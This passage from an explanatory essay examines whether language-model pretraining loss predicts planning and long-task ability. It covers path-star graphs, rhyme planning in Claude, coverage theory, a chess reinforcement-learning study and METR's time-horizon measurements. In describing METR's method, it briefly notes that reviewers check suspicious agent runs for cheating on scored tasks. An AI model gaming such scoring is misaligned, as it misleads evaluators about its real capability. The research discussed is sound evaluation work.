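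Two other methods did better on such graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. The model solved a graph with five arms and a path length of five, on which multi-token prediction with four heads failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state, and reports close to 100 percent success on every path-star graph tested. It also found that multi-token objectives made models worse at predicting the next token. A developer who compared models only by next-token loss would therefore judge these objectives harmful, even if they helped with planning.

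Mahajan and colleagues propose future summary prediction, in which a single extra head predicts a summary of the text to come. In the simplest version, the summary is the unordered set of upcoming tokens. Models trained this way perfectly solved both path-star graphs they were tested on. The method works less well when much of the coming text is unrelated to the current passage. In a test made of independent parts, its advantage over next-token training disappeared when there were more than six parts.

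Their main version learns what to include in the summary. They train a second model that reads text from right to left, so its internal state at any point depends on everything that comes afterwards. The main model then learns to predict that state from the text so far. They tested this on models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data:

| Benchmark | Next-token | Multi-token | Future summary |
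|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (reasoning questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

For mathematics and programming, the scores are percentages of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Training with future summaries scored higher than next-token training on every benchmark except GSM8K, although the difference on MATH is within the margin of error. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, the largest gain was 2.6 points, and two scores fell slightly.

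These gains are hard to interpret because training the second model roughly doubles the compute, and Mahajan and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary training at the same total compute. Under the Chinchilla law, doubling the compute would cut the excess loss by about 10 percent, so the extra compute might have produced some of the improvement. The benchmark answers are also short, so they give little evidence about long plans.

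### How short-sighted the training is

Despite its name, next-token prediction trains a transformer to prepare for later tokens as well as the next one. At every position, a transformer computes vectors called hidden states, which can be used at later positions through a mechanism called attention. The loss on a later token therefore depends on computation at earlier positions, and training adjusts that computation too.

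Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show this by treating the parameters at each position as if they were separate. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the parameters as used at position i, the gradient of the summed loss ℓ is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. The terms with j > i make the computation at position i more useful for later predictions, which can make the current prediction worse.

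The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three ways a model could be myopic, or short-sighted. Language models take the future into account, because predicting a good chess move requires working out the likely replies. They also devote some computation to tokens beyond the next one, because gradients from later predictions flow back through attention to earlier positions. But next-token training is myopic in the third sense, which is that it ignores the consequences of the model's own choices. The training text already exists, so nothing the model predicts can change what comes next.

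Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the choices of people who had plans. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't reward the model for choosing steps that lead to a useful result. Suppose half the people in the training data answer a question with "no" and stop, while the other half answer "yes" and add a long, unpredictable explanation. If a model always wrote "no", the rest of its text would be easy to predict. Training doesn't reward this, because the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of one half.

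### Preparing for later tokens

Gradients through attention allow models to prepare for later tokens, but we can't infer from this how much real models do so. A hidden state may be useful later because of deliberate preparation, which Wu and colleagues call "pre-caching", or just because it was useful for the current prediction, which they call "breadcrumbs". To tell the two apart, they trained myopic models by removing the terms with j > i and compared them with ordinary models.

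They first built a task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally has to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. This is easy if it has already computed the function at every earlier position, and very hard otherwise. In one version, the sum came up at only one position in a hundred, so each value had a 90 percent chance of never being needed. The ordinary model still computed the values in advance and had an error of 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

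On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture and passages of 64 tokens, the loss was 3.28 nats after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 percent of the reduction in loss that the ordinary model got from context.

Wu and colleagues found that preparation became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes similar results from informal experiments with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures. Passages of 64 tokens are too short to show whether models prepare for anything a page away.

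### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

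They then changed these features to test whether doing so affected the writing. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70 percent of the time, and the wording before it usually changed to fit. This is the kind of planning that matters for long tasks, because the model chose earlier words to reach a later one.

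In a discussion of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers explains why next-token training would reward looking ahead. When a model is asked what to call someone who studies the stars and answers "An astronomer", it has to predict that the next word starts with a vowel before it can choose between "A" and "An". Looking ahead lowers the loss on the next token, so training encourages it even without the gradients through attention.

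Later studies found signs of planned rhymes in other models, but disagree about how much the models depend on them. *What's the plan?* (2026) changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in many models, including small ones, by altering hidden states at the end of the previous line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used a simple classifier to identify the coming rhyme from a model's hidden state. The classifier did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, by 11 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and 38 points for the 27-billion-parameter version.

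By contrast, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found little planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets, although the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. Both results could be right. Changing a hidden state shows that a model can write toward a planned word that someone inserts, but not how often it chooses such a word itself. A classifier shows only that information about the rhyme is present, which the model may not use. A model can also rhyme without planning if it writes most of the line and then finds a word that fits.

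How a model is trained may affect how far it looks ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output contains about later tokens. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems that required looking ahead, the computation contained a good deal of information about distant tokens, even with ordinary next-token training. So next-token training can teach a model to look ahead in some tasks, though it fails on path-star.

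None of this shows that the plans are good. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that reading a model's future tokens from its hidden states may only reveal a bad plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so its couplets don't show what next-token training alone would have taught it.

### Plans with many steps

A couplet requires one choice a few words ahead, and a path-star graph requires one choice at the start. Suppose a long project has ten such choices with five options each, and any wrong choice ruins it. A model that guesses every time adds 16 nats to its total loss, which is only 0.0016 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. But it completes the project about once in ten million attempts.

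The outcome depends heavily on feedback. On a path-star graph with five arms, a model that guessed at random but could check whether its path reached the goal and try again would succeed within five attempts about two thirds of the time. If it could also check each of the ten choices in the project as it went, it would need about 50 guesses on average instead of ten million. A programmer with good tests is often close to that situation, while a scientist may not learn for months that an early choice was wrong.

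A model can also write its plan down and read it later instead of keeping all of it in hidden states. Doing this raised accuracy from 50 to 91 percent in the experiment by Thankaraj and colleagues. Bachmann and Nagarajan likewise suggest training models on step-by-step reasoning, but they doubt this would be easy for stories. Since published work rarely includes the planning behind it, developers have to get examples of good plans elsewhere or reward a model for finding its own.

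## Whether lower pretraining loss predicts success after reinforcement learning

Developers can reward a model for finding a good plan only if it sometimes finds one. On the third view of prediction loss, base models with a lower loss should find good answers more often, and so should do better after reinforcement learning. In a controlled experiment on chess puzzles, ranking the models by pretraining loss almost perfectly predicted their ranking after reinforcement learning. In other experiments, some models with an equal or lower loss did no better, or did worse.

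### Coverage

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for the property of a base model that later training depends on. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best one. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, and they cite earlier evidence that a model's best-of-N results strongly indicate how well it will do after reinforcement learning.

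Let P(y|x) be the probability that people answer question x with the text y, and Q(y|x) the probability that the model does. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of human answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that people do. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the model underweights few answers.

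The logarithm of that ratio is the model's excess loss on one complete answer. Its average over human answers is the KL divergence, and the coverage profile is the fraction of those answers on which it reaches ln N. So loss gives the average excess, but success within N tries depends on how often the excess is large. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far the model's success rate falls below the human one. If Cov_M is at most one half, about 2M ln(1/ε) tries are enough to bring the gap down to Cov_M + ε. For any model and any N of at least 2, there is some task on which the gap after N tries is at least half of Cov_2N.

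Suppose that every question has one right answer, which people always give. Model A is off by 2 nats on every question, so it gives the right answer a probability of e⁻², or 13.5 percent. Model B is perfect on 80 percent of questions and off by 10 nats on the rest, where it finds the right answer about once in 22,000 tries. Both have a KL divergence of 2 nats. With N = 16, A covers every question and B misses a fifth of them. With N = 2, A falls short on every question and B on only a fifth. Their chances of finding the right answer are:

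| Tries per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% |
| 16 | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 80% |

Loss doesn't distinguish between A and B. B is far more useful to someone who wants one answer to each question. But if a developer trains both models by reinforcement learning with 16 attempts at each question, A will usually earn a reward at least once on any question. B will almost never earn one on a fifth of the questions, so it will learn little from them.

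### Why length need not hurt coverage

Excess losses add up over a text, so the KL divergence of a whole answer generally grows with its length. Chen and colleagues prove that a low KL divergence guarantees good coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\ln N-1+1/N}$$

Like the bound from Pinsker's inequality, this bound is useless for long answers. At Chinchilla's estimated excess loss, it gives no information about a 1,000-token answer unless N exceeds e²⁵¹.

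Coverage can be much better than that, because an answer to which the model gives too little probability counts only once, however large the loss on it. Chen and colleagues show this with small transformers trained to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and goal. In 94 percent of the graphs, only one path existed. In another 5 percent, half of the layers offered a choice of two nodes, and the right choice followed a rule too complicated for the models to learn from the data they had. If a model guesses at each of these forks, every fork adds ln 2 to its excess loss, so a 24-layer graph adds three times as much as an 8-layer one. But these graphs make up only 5 percent of the test, however long the paths are. After training, the KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile didn't change with length.

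They also prove that next-token training favors good coverage. If a model gives a training answer less than one Nth of its true probability, the model's loss on that answer is at least ln N higher than the true distribution's. A model that does this for many answers therefore can't have the lowest training loss. The resulting bound on the coverage profile doesn't depend explicitly on length, and for many kinds of model it gets tighter as N grows.

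The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the data exactly and that training finds the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues analyzed ordinary gradient descent on a simple class of models and found cases in which coverage did get worse with length. Limiting the size of each update removed the problem. If no available model matches the data, training can also produce a model with worse coverage than another in the same class.

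Coverage is hard to use in practice because nobody knows the true probabilities of human answers. It can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that proves theorems in ways people rarely do would have poor coverage of human proofs, even if all its proofs were correct. When only the final answer matters, Chen and colleagues suggest applying the definition to the answer alone.

### A lower loss with worse coverage

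Chen and colleagues built another graph task to see whether loss and coverage could move in opposite directions. Each graph had four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. In 90 percent of the graphs, the correct path took even-numbered nodes in even layers and odd-numbered nodes in odd layers wherever there was a choice. In the other 10 percent, it did the reverse. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but doing so was too hard for the model.

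The model had already trained on equal numbers of both kinds, along with a third kind that had no fixed rule. As it trained on the unequal mixture, its KL divergence fell throughout, but its coverage improved at first and then got worse. Coverage got worse because the model lowered its average loss by favoring the common rule over the rare one.

A simplified version shows why. Imagine a model that knows both rules but can't tell which one applies:

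| Probability given to the common and rare rules | Excess loss per path | Success in 1 try | Success within 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 nats | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 nats | 82% | 95.7% |

The model with the lower loss does better than the other on a single try, but worse when each gets eight tries. Similarly, in the experiment, loss and coverage predicted success about equally well for small numbers of tries, but coverage predicted it better for large numbers.

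Chen and colleagues propose using a tournament to choose between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. For each pair, a developer counts how often one checkpoint gives a held-out answer at least N times the probability that the other gives it. The winner is the checkpoint that does best in its worst comparison. In the graph task, the tournament picked better checkpoints for repeated attempts than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. The tournament doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, so developers could try it on ordinary text.

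This experiment shows that loss can mislead, but not how often, because Chen and colleagues designed the data to produce the conflict. Their theory also applies most directly to best-of-N sampling, and they say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unclear.

### The chess experiment

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, directly tested the link between pretraining loss and performance after reinforcement learning. They chose chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess, written as text with four tokens per move.

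For the main comparison, Shen and colleagues took models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and saved each after several amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. Each model first learned from examples to write out possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning on puzzles then rewarded it only if every move in its solution was right.

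Success on the test puzzles rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues describe all the runs with one formula:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first try, L is its pretraining loss, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives the level of success when C equals a reference amount, C_ref. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T.

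Pretraining loss predicted success after reinforcement learning very well. The rank correlation between them was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with more success. On the fitted curve for 10²⁰ FLOP, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 nats per token raises success from about 24 to 43 percent. This reduction removes more than half of the loss in excess of the games' estimated entropy, which is 0.41 nats per token.

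These correlations use points on fitted lines rather than measured scores. The smallest models can't have used more than about 10¹⁹ FLOP in 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so their values at 10²⁰ FLOP are extrapolations. Shen and colleagues ran a better test by using the formula to predict runs they had left out when fitting it. When the formula was given the left-out model's loss, the typical error was about one percentage point. When they left out every model with 680 million parameters and also had to predict the losses, the error rose to nearly five points.

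Loss predicted success better after reinforcement learning than before it. An exponential function of loss explained 70 percent of the variation in first-try success before reinforcement learning, and 98 percent in the fitted values after it, at 10²⁰ FLOP. We would expect this if loss measures an ability that a base model doesn't yet use reliably. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of tokens.

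Reinforcement learning raised the rate of success within 16 tries much less. In models larger than 20 million parameters, that rate stayed almost flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining often improved it more than reinforcement learning did. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Most of the gain in this experiment was therefore in reliability, although reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the answers the model already ranked highest.

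### What the chess experiment held fixed

All the models learned from the same collection of games, with the same tokenization and type of architecture. The examples, puzzles and reinforcement learning method were also the same, and Shen and colleagues compared models at equal amounts of compute. Only model size and the amount of pretraining varied. A lower loss therefore nearly always means a larger model, more training or both, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss itself matters.

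The chess experiment also provides little evidence about long tasks. The test puzzles had solutions of at most 12 moves, including the opponent's, and the models could write at most 3,072 tokens per response. Even after reinforcement learning, the models had trouble finding continuations more than five moves deep. Programming can also require discovering what the problem is, whereas a chess player can see the whole position.

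To check the result outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on a mixture that was 70 percent mathematical text. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, then trained each in the same way on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower loss were again more successful after this training, and those with more pretraining improved faster. But all 14 come from a single training run in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so any other ability that improved steadily during the run would also have predicted the results.

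In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) also applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints, but used success within k tries as the predictor. Checkpoints that did better on this measure before reinforcement learning generally did better on it afterwards. They suggest using it to tell, with little compute, whether reinforcement learning will work. Success within k tries is closer to coverage than loss is, but measuring it requires problems with checkable answers.

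### Scaling laws for repeated attempts

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how success within k tries improves with pretraining alone. They used the Pythia family of models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested them on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. For a model trained with compute C, they fitted

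$$-\ln(\text{success within }k\text{ tries})=E_0(k)+\frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

This has the same form as a scaling law for loss, but its constants depend on k. On GSM8K with one try, E₀ is about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise success above e⁻², or 14 percent. By about 100 tries, E₀ is nearly zero and the ceiling disappears. The exponent α rises from 0.12 with one try to 0.38 with 10,000, so ten times as much compute reduces the second term by about 24 percent with one try and 58 percent with 10,000.

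Developers have scored far above 14 percent on GSM8K using other data and post-training, so the ceiling isn't a literal limit. The useful result is that pretraining can improve a model's chance of finding the answer at least once in many tries while barely changing its first-try score. A developer who looks only at first-try scores could conclude that more pretraining is pointless, even though it gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward.

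Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting from the number of parameters and tokens, and from the average probability that a model gives to the worked solutions supplied with the problems. The latter is close to measuring loss on only the relevant text. All three predictors forecast the results of the target, the largest model, about equally well. But the fitted constants for the worked solutions were stable even when the largest model in the fit had used about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. For the other two predictors, the constants were stable only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

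The worked-solution measure did slightly better than the others for small k and slightly worse for large k. This may be because it averages probabilities, whereas loss averages their logarithms. In the example with two models, the average probability of the right answer is 13.5 percent for A and 80 percent for B, so the measure would favor B, which is the better choice for a few tries but the worse one for many. Averaging logarithms gives much more weight to questions the model almost never gets right. That fits the chess experiment, where loss explained 77 percent of the variation in first-try success before reinforcement learning, but 89 percent of the variation in success within 16 tries.

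### Equal loss with unequal results

An early warning about comparing models by loss came from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They found three cases in which models with the same pretraining loss differed on later tasks:

- Models kept getting better at later tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling.
- Models trained by standard methods did better than models that Liu and colleagues had deliberately trained to transfer badly at the same loss.
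- Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss.

The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum. At that point, many parameter settings predict the training text equally well, and the training method affects which one a model reaches. These results predate the widespread use of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but the reasoning still applies. If two models are both near the lowest possible loss, comparing their losses gives little information about which is better.

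In other cases, more pretraining made models harder to improve with later training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this catastrophic overtraining and found it in pretrained models of several sizes and designs. Longer pretraining made later changes to the models' parameters more damaging. Their theory predicts that the problem is worst, and may be unavoidable, when the later task is very different from pretraining.

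Shen and colleagues saw no such reversal in chess or mathematics, where more pretraining kept helping, possibly because their later tasks closely resembled the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning may also do less damage than the fine-tuning that Springer and colleagues studied. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Overtraining is therefore a definite problem for fine-tuning, but how much it limits reinforcement learning is less clear.

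Differences in training data are probably the most common reason that loss fails to predict performance. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of reasoning and common sense. Ge and colleagues also measured various open models' loss per character on text from benchmark problems, to allow for their different tokenizers. Models with the same average loss had different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

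Ge and colleagues improved the predictions by giving each token its own weight. A language model assigns the weights, which are then adjusted until the weighted loss matches the benchmark scores of known models. On six benchmarks, the method then predicted the scores of other models with a mean squared error of around 0.001, which corresponds to about three percentage points. As with LongPPL, much of the missing information was already in the losses on individual tokens. But choosing the weights requires the benchmark scores of many models, so the method can't yet be used to find which tokens matter for a task that no model has done.

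Even a perfect forecast of average success wouldn't show which problems a model will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent reinforcement learning runs from the same base model tended to improve performance on the same problems, but that these problems differed between base models. What later training can add therefore depends on something about the base model. Existing checkpoints predicted the improvements better than signals available in advance did.

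### When loss ranks models correctly

Pretraining loss is a good guide to success after reinforcement learning when models have learned from the same mixture of text with the same tokenizer, and developers give them the same later training on tasks that resemble that text. The gaps in loss also have to be large compared with the effects of other differences between the models. The gaps were large enough in chess, but not among the 26 models of Bertsch and colleagues, which had similar losses but different designs. These conditions often hold for a developer deciding how large a model to train, but almost never for someone comparing finished models from two companies.

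The number of attempts per problem also matters. If a developer can run only eight, a correct answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts is nearly useless, even if a slightly lower loss made it ten times more likely.

On long tasks, small differences in loss might matter far more than they do in a chess puzzle. Suppose one model has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, spread evenly over a good solution, and another has 0.0005. On a solution of 1,000 tokens, the first needs roughly 2.7 times as many tries as a person would, and the second 1.6 times. On a solution of 10,000 tokens, the first needs about 22,000 times as many and the second about 150 times. Reinforcement learning could then work for the second model and fail for the first, though the two looked almost equal on short tasks. But if the excess comes from a few kinds of problem that the models can't do at all, as in the experiment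 with longer graphs, the gap needn't widen with length.

None of these studies tests which of the two happens on tasks that last for hours. A suitable test would start from base models that differ only in size and amount of pretraining, train them all the same way on software or research projects, and compare the longest projects each can finish. It would be expensive, because every attempt is long and the weaker models may almost never succeed.

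## What the performance of AI agents on long tasks shows

Outside evaluators can't choose how a company trains its models, but they can give a finished agent a long task and see whether it succeeds. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and shows it the results. These tests measure performance on long tasks directly, but the results reflect everything the developer did, not just how far it lowered pretraining loss.

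### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known measure, METR's time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR finds an agent's horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. If too few succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate.
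2. The agent attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's success to task length.

The curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant α is higher for a more capable agent, and β shows how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the odds are even, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80 percent horizon, where the odds are four to one, is shorter.

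A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two hours are how long a newcomer would need, such as a freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project.

METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, than solving a thousand separate one-hour problems, which a thousand people could each do one of. METR scores only the final result, so an agent can make mistakes and correct them, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. This makes the horizon a better measure of recovery from mistakes than the running-sum test, in which any mistake ended the count.

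### The trend and its upper end

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued and held for real software work, AI systems would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

Time horizons have since grown faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast with a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

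| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

These figures come from different versions of METR's task collection, so small differences between them mean little. The highest figures are also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the tasks, and few were hard enough to show where it would fail. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

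METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error doesn't affect the growth rate if the factor is the same for short and long tasks. It would affect the growth rate if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check with the public data.

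### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler explanation of the same data. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a person would take. Its probability of success on a task of length t is then

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where h, the half-life, is the 50 percent horizon. This is the formula that links step accuracy to task length, with minutes in place of steps. It explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. With a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

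The model predicts an agent's horizon at any level of reliability. The 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50 percent. If horizons double every four months, the same calculation gives two years.

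METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Predictions for high reliability therefore depend on the shape of the curve.

Ord compared the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives figures from that month of about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The prediction of 0.32 lies between them, so the ratio can't decide between Ord's curve and METR's. The two differ far more on tasks well beyond the horizon. For an agent with a horizon of one hour:

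| Task length | Half-life model | Logistic curve with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Ord found that both curves fitted the 2025 data about equally well, and he preferred the half-life curve because it has one adjustable number instead of two. He presented the half-life pattern as a rough regularity in one collection of tasks and asked for a formal test.

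### Whether the curve is flattening

If agents repair their mistakes, success should fall more slowly with task length than a half-life implies. In Miranda's two-state model, success would eventually stop falling.

The people METR tested did better than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant rate would give 6.25 percent at 12 hours, but he gets that figure by halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, which gives 0.4 percent at 12 hours, so people exceeded the prediction by much more than Ord thought. He suggested that they may be better at correcting failed steps.

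Agents' curves seem to have become more like the human one. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* found that they had flattened over time, and that by Claude Opus 4.5 their slope roughly matched the human testers'. The commenter called the trend noisy, and it became statistically significant across companies only with that model.

There is some evidence against this trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared ways of fitting the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Giving every model the same slope predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. Forecasters therefore shouldn't rely on differences between the estimated slopes. The true slopes may still differ, since separate slopes are hard to estimate from so few tasks.

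The flatter the curve, the more a given improvement lengthens an agent's horizon. An improvement that adds 1 to the agent's log odds of success on every task makes the horizon 2.7 times as long if the slope β is 0.7, and 7 times as long if β is 0.35. If the curve is flat enough, even a modest improvement can produce an absurdly long horizon.

Even clear flattening wouldn't prove that agents recover from errors, because, as Ord points out, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same effect. Suppose an agent never repairs a mistake and has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It succeeds on 58 percent of one-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to that figure would predict 12 percent success on four-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 36 percent, nearly all of them from the easier half.

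Tasks of the same length seem to differ a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin toss, six runs on a task would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent if runs were independent.

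This counts against a literal reading of the half-life, in which an agent fails at some random minute. But the half-life model could still hold across tasks. A longer task may be more likely to contain a step the agent can't do, so success could fall exponentially with length even if every repeat of a task had the same result. Neither trying again nor reducing the rate of random slips would prevent such failures.

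Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, one that completes 90 percent of two-minute tasks would complete 21 percent of 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises more steeply, among tasks that take weeks.

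### Running a vending machine

METR's tasks end when the agent hands in its work. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studied ongoing work in their 2025 paper *Vending-Bench*. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context window, so the agent also has tools for keeping notes.

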